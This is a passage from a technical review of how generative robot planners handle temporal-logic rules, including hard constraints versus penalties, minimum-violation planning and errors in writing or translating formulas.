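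The critic learns from recorded trajectories, with a reward of 1 for completing a formula and −1 for violating it. During training, a program pairs short pieces of these recordings with whole formulas and with every part of a formula that could remain to be satisfied. The critic can therefore learn the value of the early stages of a task even if no recording completes the task.

A batch of nearly identical options would leave the critic little to choose from. Feng and colleagues therefore push the options apart during denoising by increasing the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two options with similarity $c$, this is

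$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2,$$

which is 0 for options that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones. On new formulas in the large maze, successful runs took 517 steps on average with this term and 647 without it. Guiding the denoising with the critic's gradient instead gave 906 steps and lower-quality options.

When pushing a T-shaped block, DOPPLER satisfied 87.4% of the training formulas and 94.1% of new ones, compared with 71.9% and 62.9% for LTLDoG-R. On the real robot, across 80 runs per method, choosing again during execution helped. In some of these runs, someone perturbed the robot by moving it by hand.

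| Room | LTLDoG | LTLDoG, perturbed | DOPPLER | DOPPLER, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 70% | 45% | 95% | 95% |
| Office | 30% | 15% | 95% | 85% |

Unlike the scheduling method, DOPPLER has no proof that its plans satisfy the formula, and its LTL formulas have no time windows. An explicit schedule is the better starting point for a task with strict deadlines, ideally with rescheduling when the robot falls behind. Both methods can only produce stages that resemble something in the recordings.

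### Training the planner on formulas

DOPPLER's critic, like LTLDoG's learned evaluator, takes the formula as an input, but the diffusion model that generates the trajectories does not. *TeLoGraF* (Meng and Fan, 2025) trains the generator itself on formulas. It turns each STL formula into a graph with one node for every operator and proposition. The nodes contain the time windows and the positions and sizes of the objects. A graph neural network compresses the graph into a list of 256 numbers, which a flow-matching model takes as input along with the robot's starting state.

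Training on formulas requires trajectories that satisfy them. Meng and Fan generated 40,000 formulas for each of five simulated environments and used conventional planners to find two trajectories that satisfy each formula. The formulas came from four families: reach one goal, reach one of several sets of goals, reach goals in a fixed order, and reach some goals before others.

The main benefit is speed, because the program encodes the formula once and then samples normally, whereas gradient guidance evaluates the formula at every denoising step. With ten sampling steps, TeLoGraF planned for a simulated robot arm 124 times as fast as a gradient-based optimiser and satisfied more formulas.

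TeLoGraF does worse on formulas it wasn't trained on. With a simulated car, it satisfied 97% of the training formulas but only 45% of new ones from the same four families. For each formula, the program sampled 1,024 trajectories and picked the one with the highest robustness, so for more than half of the new formulas, none of the 1,024 satisfied the formula. Formulas with several goals caused most of the difficulty.

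Meng and Fan also rewrote formulas without changing their meaning, for example from "A and B" to "A and B and B". Satisfaction fell for every type of network they tried, though less for those that process the formula as a graph. The planner's output therefore depends partly on how a formula is written. With a scheduler that works from the formula's meaning, the only effect would be planning for B twice.

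This kind of sampling also doesn't directly check whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. If the network processes the formula incorrectly, it can produce a smooth, plausible trajectory that violates the formula, and the sampling won't correct it. TeLoGraF adds a check by scoring the finished trajectories, which requires exact object positions. Meng and Fan recommend a safety filter or backup policy for real-world use.

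### Formulas with camera images

*Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the object positions from the formula's graph and gives the planner images instead. Each node that refers to an object learns to attend to the part of the image that shows that object. Swapping two objects' identities in the formula while leaving the images unchanged tended to move the attention to the other object. The table compares how often at least one sampled trajectory satisfied the formula for this planner and for a version given exact positions.

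| Environment and input | 1 sample | 16 samples | 256 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, images | 3.4% | 22.7% | 52.9% | 67.5% |
| Robot arm, exact positions | 4.7% | 30.2% | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| Walking robot in a maze, images | 43.8% | 85.9% | 96.4% | – |
| Walking robot in a maze, exact positions | 61.5% | 89.1% | 96.9% | – |

With many samples, the planner did about as well with images as with exact positions, or better. But the program used the simulator's exact positions to check whether any sample had succeeded. A robot with only images can't do this, and Liu and colleagues note that it would need a learned way to rank the samples. Without one, the single-sample column better indicates what such a robot would achieve. If every task had a 3.4% chance of success per sample, 1,024 samples would almost always include a success, so the planner must have had practically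 no chance on many of the tasks it failed.

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It adds an STL formula as a third input, using a graph encoder like TeLoGraF's. The encoder first learns to predict the robustness of recorded trajectories. The whole model then learns to imitate trajectories that satisfy their formulas. Finally, it trains on pairs of trajectories for the same instruction and learns to prefer the one that satisfies the formula over the one that violates it.

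The test used a simulated drone that had to visit regions in a given order while its position obeyed the formula. Each table cell gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the formula, then the percentage that completed the instruction.

| Training | Formulas seen in training | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formulas | 41.3 / 90.5 | 50.0 / 93.9 | 56.8 / 89.3 |
| Imitation only | 61.7 / 87.2 | 59.5 / 91.2 | 64.5 / 85.2 |
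| Imitation and maximising robustness | 76.2 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 75.9 | 77.5 / 68.6 |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0 / 89.0 | 74.8 / 92.2 | 82.0 / 87.5 |

Training the model to maximise robustness made it follow the instruction less closely, much as strong guidance made simulated traffic less realistic. Using the pairs avoided most of this problem. These figures are averages over individual executed runs, unlike the results with 1,024 attempts, so they better reflect ordinary use. The result for new structures is encouraging but narrow, because it covers 49 formulas from three templates and the drone satisfied more than half of them without being given any formula. Writing the formula into the instruction as text, without a graph, also worked fairly well, with 70.1% satisfaction on formulas with new numbers.

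Logic-VLA, as Wang and colleagues define it, chooses its actions from the current observation, the instruction and the formula, so it has no explicit record of which stages the drone has already completed. *GraF-VTA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extends Vision-TL-Action with a short history of images, keeping the current ones in detail and older ones more coarsely. The robot executes the first part of each plan, then replans from new images. On the robot arm, adding the history raised the share of tasks with at least one success in 256 samples from 53.9% to 62.5%.

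With a simulated car that replanned as it drove, GraF-VTA scored 64.1%, against 27.3% for an adapted version of Logic-VLA. This measure again allows 1,024 attempts per task, so it's a poor estimate of how often a single drive would succeed. GraF-VTA can also take an encoding of the formula's automaton as input, but this encoding stays at the automaton's initial state throughout the run. So the planner must infer its progress from the images, which may show no sign of an event that has dropped out of the history. A program that tracks the automaton's current state, or the remaining formula as DOPPLER does, would address this more directly.

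### Many robots at once

A team of robots makes a formula longer in another way, because every robot adds its own tasks and has to avoid all the others. A conventional optimiser that plans each robot's path as $K$ straight segments needs extra variables for every pair of robots and every pair of their segments. For $N$ robots, their number grows in proportion to

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,K^2.$$

A group of 32 robots has 496 pairs, and a group of 128 has 8,128. Eappen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this kind of optimiser ran out of time on simple tasks with only five robots.

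DIFF-MA, their diffusion planner, avoids much of this work because it handles the interactions only through guidance. A new team or new formulas need no retraining, as long as the goals lie within the area covered in training. The planner scales each robot's gradient to the same length, so a robot with a large violation doesn't get a larger correction than the rest. It can also handle team formulas, such as "at least three robots visit the loading bay".

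DIFF-MA takes about one second per plan, compared with more than ten for the optimisers. An earlier learned planner took less than a tenth of a second, but it gave every robot the same formula and needed hours of retraining for a new formula.

Collisions during execution are a bigger obstacle than planning time. The share of runs without a collision fell from 89% with 32 robots to 42% with 128. If each robot's risk had stayed the same, the share would have fallen only to about 63%. The larger drop suggests that each robot's risk rose, although the larger team also used a larger map.

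DIFF-MA also relaxes time constraints by measuring time windows in steps of the plan instead of seconds, and each robot moves through its plan at its own pace. A robot can satisfy "reach the loading bay within ten steps" even if traffic delays it for several minutes. This is acceptable when only the order of visits matters, but not when two robots have to meet at a particular time.

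## Forbidding violations or putting a price on them

The more rules a specification contains, the more likely they are to conflict with each other or with the robot's task. When they do, the robot's behavior depends on how its planner treats violations. A hard constraint forbids them, while soft guidance in effect adds a penalty, so the robot breaks a rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

### A detour and a price

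Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to the kitchen and should keep out of the nursery. The route through the nursery is 10 metres long. The planner picks the route with the lowest total of length and penalty, and entering the nursery carries a penalty of 20 metres, so the nursery route costs 30. The robot's choice then depends on which other doors are open:

| Shortest permitted route | With a price of 20 metres | With a hard constraint |
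|---|---|---|
| 16 m | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| 35 m | Crosses the nursery | Takes the detour |
| None | Crosses the nursery | Returns no plan |

The robot should not cross the nursery to avoid a long detour if a baby is asleep there. But if the owner only wants to spare the carpet, crossing is probably fine, and refusing to bring the cup would be silly.

In a generative planner, the effect of a penalty also depends on the learned probabilities. If the model assigns the nursery route 1,000 times the probability of the detour, the penalty has to lower the nursery route's log-probability by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ just to make the two equally likely.

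Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed prices for requirements that are not negotiable. They write about training neural networks, but much of the argument applies to planning too. A price sets a rate of exchange and leaves the permitted amount of violation open. Sometimes no price produces the right amount. Suppose the robot may spend at most two minutes in the nursery and has three routes:

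| Total time | Time in the nursery | Cost at a price of $c$ per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 4 min | $10 + 4c$ |
| 14 min | 2 min | $14 + 2c$ |
| 16 min | 0 min | $16$ |

The fastest permitted route takes 14 minutes. It costs less than the 10-minute route only if $c$ is above 2, and less than the 16-minute route only if $c$ is below 1, so a planner that minimises the total cost never picks it.

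Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties make it easy to relax a rule without anyone noticing. Changing "two minutes" to "three minutes" visibly changes the rule, whereas lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold, such as keeping the carpet clean.

A penalty weight that works for one job may also fail for the next. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, Jia and How (2026) studied a simulated delivery robot that should keep off lawns, unless doing so means taking a route with a kerb it cannot climb. The total lawn penalty can grow with the length of the trip, so a weight that prioritises avoiding such kerbs on a short trip may prioritise avoiding lawns on a long one.

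Their method recalculates the weight at every step. Let $f$ be the lawn cost and $g$ the cost of impassable ground. The program moves each sampled path against the direction

$$\nabla f + w\,\nabla g, \qquad w = \max\left(\frac{\phi - \nabla f\cdot\nabla g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},\ 0\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the rate at which $g$ has to fall. The weight $w$ is zero if avoiding the lawn already reduces $g$ fast enough, and otherwise it is just large enough to achieve that. The program then keeps the candidates with nearly the lowest $g$, and among those the ones with nearly the lowest $f$.

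Jia and How ran 60 deliveries three times with a diffusion policy. The robot drove an average of 9.2 metres on grass per delivery without steering, 6.3 to 6.8 metres with the best fixed weights they found, and 2.6 metres with their method, which recalculates the weight. With their method, the robot completed about 56 of the 60 deliveries, compared with 50 or 51 for fixed weights, but drove about 9 metres further per delivery. On a set of manipulation tasks, where the stakes vary less, a well-tuned fixed weight did just as well. Recalculating the weight seems to help mainly when the stakes differ from job to job.

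### When the rules leave no plan

Hard constraints, by contrast, can leave a planner with no solution. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) describes a self-driving car that must make way for an ambulance, never cross the double yellow line and keep a minimum distance from everything around it. In a narrow street, there may be no manoeuvre that satisfies all three rules. A planner that treats them all as hard then typically stops the car, which blocks the ambulance. Wu and Lyu cite reports of robotaxis doing this in San Francisco and, more recently, of a similar event in Austin.

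One minor part of a formula can make the whole formula unsatisfiable. If a robot has to visit ten rooms and one of them is locked, no plan satisfies the formula, even though nine visits would be far better than none. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) therefore lets users state in advance which relaxations they would prefer.

When a planner forbids violations, getting no plan can be useful because it shows a person that the rules conflict. A planner that only penalizes violations would break one of the rules without reporting it. Returning no plan is reasonable for a robot arm that can wait for instructions, but not for a car in traffic, which can't wait.

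Raising the penalty for violations until they stop can cause the same paralysis. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to reach a goal along a lane blocked by a forbidden region. The robot could reach the goal only by entering the region or leaving the lane, but it could satisfy both rules by standing still. The table gives the number of runs out of 20.

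| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the region | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the rules first, then seek the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One price for both rules, 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| One price for both rules, 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Separate prices, 0.5 for the region and 0.02 for the lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| TierCEM: progress, then region, then lane | 20 | 0 | 20 |

At every shared penalty tested from 0.05 to 2, the robot entered the region in all 20 runs. At a shared penalty of 5, it hardly ever reached the goal. Using separate penalties worked only after tuning.

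TierCEM, the paper's own method, doesn't need penalty weights. It draws many candidate plans and removes those that make no progress, then those that enter the region, then those that leave the lane. If a step would remove every remaining candidate, TierCEM keeps the ones that violate that rule least and ignores all lower-ranked rules. It then draws new candidates near the best ones and repeats. Swapping the ranks of the region and lane rules changed which of the two the robot broke.

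TierCEM still has other settings to tune. It reached the goal in all 10 runs with the recommended spread of candidates, but in only 2 of 10 with a slightly narrower one. Its advantage also shrank when Roldan Sanchez and colleagues used DINO-WM to predict the outcomes of pushing a T-shaped block. With the forbidden region ranked above the lane, TierCEM left the block 58 pixels from the goal on average, and the robot spent 10% of the time in the region. With separate penalties, the figures were 46 pixels and 12%. The method that put the rules first almost never broke them, but it left the block 105 pixels from the goal.

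### Planning for the least violation

*Minimum-violation planning* looks for the plan that breaks the rules least when no plan can satisfy them all. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) gives each LTL formula a reward and searches for the plan whose satisfied formulas have the largest total reward. If an important formula is worth 10 and three lesser ones are worth 4 each, the planner will violate the important one to satisfy the other three. Rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1 prevent this, because each is larger than the sum of the smaller ones.

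In this scheme, a plan earns a formula's whole reward if it satisfies the formula and nothing otherwise. A car that has crossed into the left lane for one second has already lost the reward for "always stay in the right lane", so moving back gains nothing. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) fixed this by measuring how much time has to be erased from a run for the rest to satisfy the rule. If the car spends six seconds in the left lane to pass a parked vehicle, erasing those six seconds is enough, so the level of violation is 6 times the rule's priority.

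To compute this number, their program adds extra transitions to the rule's automaton, so that a run can continue after breaking the rule. Each extra transition has a weight, and the lowest total weight of any run through the automaton gives the level of violation. The planner first requires the car to reach its destination, then minimises violations from the most important group of rules to the least important, and only then minimises travel time. The destination comes first because the car could otherwise avoid breaking any rules by staying parked. Reyes Castro and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a real autonomous car. The problem has since become standard enough that *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives it a section.

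The measure suits prohibitions better than tasks. For example, under the usual meaning of "until", the rule "never enter the kitchen until you have been cleaned" also requires the cleaning to happen. If the robot spends five seconds in the kitchen and is cleaned later, the level is 5. If it is never cleaned, the whole run has to be erased, because erasing only parts of it cannot add a cleaning, while an empty run satisfies every rule by convention. The level is then the length of the whole run, even if the robot never went near the kitchen.

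STL robustness measures how severely a plan violates a specification, but not for how long. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026), a car must leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. The robustness of "always in the lane" depends only on how far the car strays, so a car that returns to its lane gets the same score as one that strays equally far and never returns. Halder and colleagues add a term for how long the violation lasts.

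They then compare plans *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words: a lower-ranked rule matters only when the plans tie on every rule above it. Applied to exact scores, this comparison is too sensitive. A plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 would beat one with 3.006 and 2. Halder and colleagues therefore round each violation to one of a few levels, with the following results for the car:

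| Manoeuvre | Collision | Lack of progress | Outside the lane | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes and does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes with the most progress and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined number is a binary number with one digit for the collision level, three for progress and two for the lane. It equals 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. Weighted penalties can therefore reproduce a strict order of priority exactly, provided each violation has a known, limited number of levels. Rounding scores to levels can reverse the order of two plans whose scores fall into the same level, so someone has to decide which differences are too small to matter.

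Wu and Lyu combine hard and soft rules in one problem. Their program keeps the non-negotiable STL formulas as hard constraints and gives each negotiable formula $i$ an allowance $\delta_i$:

$$\min \sum_i \delta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_{\text{hard}} \ge 0, \quad \rho_i \ge -\delta_i, \quad \delta_i \ge 0.$$

If the minimum total is zero, a plan satisfies every formula. Otherwise, the allowances show which formulas the plan breaks and by how much. But adding them up treats a metre of one violation as equal to a metre of another. If the car can make way for the ambulance by going 0.5 metres over the yellow line or by coming 0.4 metres too close to a cyclist, minimising the total selects the plan that passes too close to the cyclist. Wu and Lyu address this with a second stage, which looks at other plans whose total allowance is at or near the minimum. It compares them by the probability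 of a collision, its severity and the vulnerability of the person or vehicle involved.

### A robot arm and a forbidden square

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) compares forbidding violations with pricing them, using the same planner, world model and rules for both. A simulated robot arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a three-by-three grid of cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. The cube starts in an outer cell and has to reach the opposite one, and the centre cell is forbidden. The planner works in the latent space of the world model DINO-WM, which predicts the result of each push. Small networks called probes read the cube's position and the colour of a sign from the latent state. The planner grows a tree of plans up to three pushes long, executes the first push of the best plan, then plans again.

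The rules are in *defeasible deontic logic*, not LTL. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and "defeasible" means that one rule can override another. A green sign overrides the ban on the centre, so the ban acts like a conditional "always avoid":

$$\square(\neg\text{green} \rightarrow \neg\text{centre}).$$

The cube has to visit a yellow check-in cell to get a green sign. If it has already been in the centre by then, the sign turns red instead, and the rules forbid any further movement.

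Waldner and colleagues ran four agents for 400 episodes each:

- The pruning agent discards every push that it predicts will break the ban.
- The paying agent minimises the cube's final distance from the goal plus 6.7 centimetres, half a cell, for each predicted violation.
- The unconstrained agent ignores the rules.
- The oracle prunes like the first agent but uses the cube's true position from the simulator.

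The pruning agent reached the goal in 66.2% of episodes and complied with the rules in 64.7%. The oracle complied in 93%. Waldner and colleagues also scored the ban on the centre by itself, which allows a comparison with the other agents:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Complied with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Paying | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Unconstrained | 99.8% | 11.3% |

Much of the pruning agent's 30-point deficit in success comes from the red sign, so it can't all be attributed to forbidding violations. The pruning agent obeyed the order to stop moving all 1,311 times it applied, so an accidental violation could end its episode. The agent penalized for violations obeyed the order 38% of the time, and the unconstrained agent never did.

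Most of the accidents came from prediction errors. The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 centimetres on average, by more than 6.7 centimetres for one push in ten, and by more than 19 centimetres, well over a cell's width, for one in a hundred. A cube in the middle of a side cell is about 2.2 centimetres from the centre cell, so even an average error can put it there.

Adding a safety margin, by having the pruning agent treat the cube as 4 centimetres larger than it was, raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7%. Success rose as well, which suggests that accidents had caused more failures than detours had. But the margin can't grow indefinitely. If it applies on every side, the cube and the margin facing the centre already take up 13 of the 13.3 centimetres between the centre cell and the edge of the grid.

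The penalised agent had a different problem, because its penalty was small compared with what a violation could gain. Suppose the cube has to move from the middle of the top row to the middle of the bottom row, one cell per push, and the planner looks three pushes ahead. Two pushes through the centre reach the goal but incur a penalty of 6.7 centimetres. Three pushes around the centre incur no penalty but leave the cube one cell short, a distance of 13.3 centimetres, so the planner picks the violation. If it looked four pushes ahead, the detour would reach the goal without a violation, and any penalty above zero would be enough. The right penalty therefore depends on how far ahead the planner looks.

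Waldner and colleagues then rescored the same episodes under other interpretations of the ban. The ban could apply to the whole cube or only its midpoint, and throughout each push or only when the cube is at rest.

| Reading of the ban | Pruning | Paying | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube, throughout | 65.5% | 44.8% | 11.3% |
| Whole cube, at rest | 83.3% | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| Midpoint, throughout | 94.8% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
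| Midpoint, at rest | 97.8% | 68.0% | 35.2% |

The pruning agent's compliance varied by up to 32.3 points depending on the reading, more than the gap between that agent and the oracle. The agents ranked in the same order under all four readings. The table also shows that in most of the pruning agent's violations, only an edge or corner of the cube entered the centre cell, while the penalty agent pushed the cube's midpoint through it in 44% of episodes.

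Defeasible deontic logic can also state what to do after a violation, which an "always" formula cannot do because, once violated, it stays false whatever the agent does next. Here, a cube in the forbidden centre must move to the nearest legal cell. This repair rule applied 129 times for the pruning agent, but in 68 of those cases the probe had wrongly located the cube in the centre.

The repair rule proved useful when Waldner and colleagues changed the rules mid-episode. They turned the sign white and added a rule that the cube must return to its starting cell when the sign is white. At that moment, the cube was in the centre in 152 of 400 episodes, and in 112 of those a green sign had permitted it to be there. A planner with only a hard ban would have had no compliant plan, since the cube was already in violation. With the repair rule, the cube left the centre by the next step in 114 of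 the 152 cases, and the cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 episodes.

The logic took 17 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each push, so computing time is no reason to avoid rules of this kind.

### Which rules to forbid and which to price

A hard constraint is better when no saving of time or effort would justify a violation and the robot can safely stop if it finds no plan. A robot arm near a person usually meets both conditions. A penalty suits a rule that its author would break for a good enough reason, such as keeping off the carpet, especially if the time and effort at stake are similar from one job to the next. If they vary a lot, or if several rules can conflict, a ranking of the rules is easier to get right than a set of penalties.

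In the cube experiment, forbidding violations led to higher compliance than penalizing them under every reading of the ban, even though both agents used the same flawed predictions. A safety margin improved compliance further. Inaccurate predictions, which are why Kapoor and colleagues accept violations in the soft version of SafeDec, are therefore a weaker argument for penalties than they may seem.

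Many robots will need both treatments. For a generative planner, they fit into one distribution:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\;\mathbf{1}[\tau \models \varphi_{\text{hard}}]\;\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i v_i(\tau)\Big).$$

The middle factor is 1 if the plan satisfies the hard formula and 0 otherwise, as in masking. The last factor is the exponential weighting of soft guidance, where $v_i$ measures how badly the plan breaks negotiable rule $i$ and $w_i$ sets how heavily that violation is penalized. Following the negotiable rules more closely cannot make up for breaking the hard formula. Keeping the hard formula short makes it less likely to rule out every plan.

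The robot still needs something to do if that happens. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) argues for letting a self-driving car break minor traffic rules when the stakes are high, with penalties that experts in ethics and traffic law would set. Halder and colleagues are more cautious and require a safety operator or a separate verification program to approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

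## Whether the formula and its propositions mean what was intended

A hard constraint guarantees that a plan satisfies its formula, which helps only if the formula expresses what the user meant. Suppose a robot must be cleaned before it enters the kitchen. The person writing the formula might misplace a bracket. Even if the formula is right, the program that decides whether "cleaned" is true might classify a wet but still dirty robot as clean. In either case, the plan can pass the check and the robot can still track dirt into the kitchen. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) similarly notes that plans from LIMP, a planner that follows written instructions, are correct only relative to the translated specification, the link between the formula's terms and real places, and the actions the planner models.

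### Formulas that permit the wrong thing

Feng and colleagues tested LTLDoG in a maze with three forbidden blocks. The faulty rule for these blocks, "always not (left and middle and right)", has "and" where the intended rule has "or". It forbids only being in all three blocks at once, so every plan satisfies it. Robustness does not reveal this mistake. Suppose the ball is 0.5 metres inside the left block, 2 metres from the middle one and 5 metres from the right one. The correct formula scores this step −0.5, while the faulty formula scores it +5, the distance to the farthest block. A large margin protects against errors in the measured distances but not in the formula. Guidance with the faulty formula would push the ball away from the right block even when that took it deeper into the left one.

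A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, which logicians call *vacuous satisfaction*. This convention is often reasonable, since a robot hasn't broken the smoke alarm rule if no alarm sounds, but it can inflate test results. If the alarm sounds in 5 of 100 runs and the robot ignores it every time, 95% of all runs satisfy the rule, but none of the runs that test it do.

"Eventually the cup is on the table" is satisfied even if the robot knocks over a vase on the way or takes the cup away afterwards. The user has to add "always not (vase broken)", and use ◇□ instead of ◇ if the cup should still be on the table at the end.

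Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for ten realistic formulas about visiting four regions. They told it that the regions don't overlap and that it should check each formula. They judged one formula vacuous and three others wrong for their descriptions. Two more also fail to match their descriptions, in the first and last rows here:

| GPT-4's description | Its formula | What the formula permits |
|---|---|---|
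| Visit p₂ only after p₀ and then p₁ | ◇(p₀ ∧ ◇p₁) → ◇p₂ | Going straight to p₂ |
| Visit p₀ and p₁ before p₂ | ◇(p₀ ∧ p₁) → ◇p₂ | Anything, as the robot is never in p₀ and p₁ at once |
| Visit at least three regions | ◇p₀ ∨ ◇p₁ ∨ ◇p₂ ∨ ◇p₃ | Visiting only one |
| Visit p₃ last | ◇(p₀ ∧ ◇(p₁ ∧ ◇p₂)) ∧ □(¬p₃ U (p₀ ∧ ◇(p₁ ∧ ◇p₂))) | Nothing, as the last step would have to be in p₀, p₁ and p₂ at once |
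| Avoid p₃ until all the others have been visited | ¬p₃ U (◇p₀ ∧ ◇p₁ ∧ ◇p₂) | Entering p₃ first and visiting the others later |
| Avoid p₂ and p₃ until p₀ and then p₁ have been visited | ¬(p₂ ∨ p₃) U (p₀ ∧ ◇p₁) | Entering p₂ between p₀ and p₁ |

The mistake in the fifth row is easy to make. "Until they have been visited" refers to the past, but ◇ refers to the future, so the condition is already true at the first step of any plan that visits the three regions later. A correct version is (¬p₃ U p₀) ∧ (¬p₃ U p₁) ∧ (¬p₃ U p₂).

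A program can catch some of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a translator from English to LTL that rejects any formula that every sequence satisfies or that none does. This check would pass the faulty rule for the three blocks, because it doesn't include the fact that the blocks are separate. The remedy is to write such facts as a formula $D$, here "the robot is in at most one region at a time". The rule $\varphi$ then forbids nothing if no sequence satisfies $D \wedge \neg\varphi$, and forbids everything if no sequence satisfies $D \wedge \varphi$. Testing for both would catch the rule for the three blocks and the second and fourth rows of the table. The other four formulas would pass because they are sensible rules, though not the intended ones.

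### How well people check formulas

Only someone who knows what was intended can reject a sensible but unintended rule, and people are bad at this. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with an STL formula that constrained one team's moves. The participants had to decide whether every path that satisfied the formula would win, whether some would lose, or whether no path could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. Writing the formula out in English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference.

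When a formula permitted a loss, participants misjudged it more than half the time. This is the worse mistake for a safety rule, because the reader approves a formula that allows the harm. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this with 55 people and a simpler game, in which the agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near its opponents. Participants judged whether a formula was valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some had to draw three winning paths before calling a formula valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. For part of this group, a program also checked whether their paths satisfied the formula.

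| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Participants may have stopped looking once they had found three winning paths, although three don't show that every path wins. When a formula permitted a loss, people who drew without feedback and answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied the formula. They could follow the formula but didn't notice that it also allowed losing paths.

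Most of the participants were not experts and the formulas had 43 to 97 symbols, so a short household rule should be easier to check. I would still not count on human review alone. → 

Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program search for edge cases, such as paths that only just satisfy the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes one such tool, STL Debugger, which generates example behaviours for a formula. The tool exposed differences between what formulas meant and what their writers intended, even when the writers had a background in logic.

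A generative planner can easily produce such examples by sampling plans and showing the user those that satisfy the formula. In the LTLDoG maze, about nine in ten of plain Diffuser's plans entered a forbidden block. The faulty formula would accept all of those plans, so the first plan shown would probably reveal the mistake. A fault that appears in only 1% of satisfying plans is harder to find, because the user would have to look at about 300 of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

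### Translating instructions into formulas

Most users will describe a rule in ordinary language and let a program write the formula. The main alternative, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), is to learn the rule from examples of good behaviour. In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) extract an STL rule from demonstrations. Their guarantee then covers the learned rule, which could include a habit that nobody intended as a rule.

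Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, count a translation as correct if it accepts exactly the same sequences as the intended formula. Producing a grammatical formula is much easier than producing a correct one. In Quansah and Bonnah's tests, 86% of the translations passed the check for trivial formulas, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference. Their reinforcement learning stage rewards formulas that parse, pass the check and need few repairs, so a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning gets full reward. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of grammatical formulas from the language model Mistral-7B from 10.0% to 92.8%, and the share of correct ones from 7.1% to 38.5%. Both systems use small language models, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

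Schön and colleagues rule out grammatical errors by having their translator answer multiple-choice questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one. Fixed rules then assemble the formula from the answers. For nested instructions, another version picks one operator or proposition at a time. On a new set of instructions for a mine rover, the best fine-tuned language model they tested made 3.6 times as many errors as their method. A translator with a fixed list of questions cannot produce a rule that the list doesn't cover, even if the user states it clearly.

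SELP, the task planner by Wu and colleagues, improves translation by voting. A language model paraphrases the instruction 20 times, and a fine-tuned model translates each paraphrase 10 times. A program sorts the 200 formulas into groups of logically equivalent ones and picks the largest group. For "once you've visited A, the following step requires you to visit B", most of the formulas in their example require B right after A, but one paraphrase led to "visit A, and B at some later point". Voting outweighs such strays:

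| Test instructions | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Sorting blocks | 87.4% | 95.2% |

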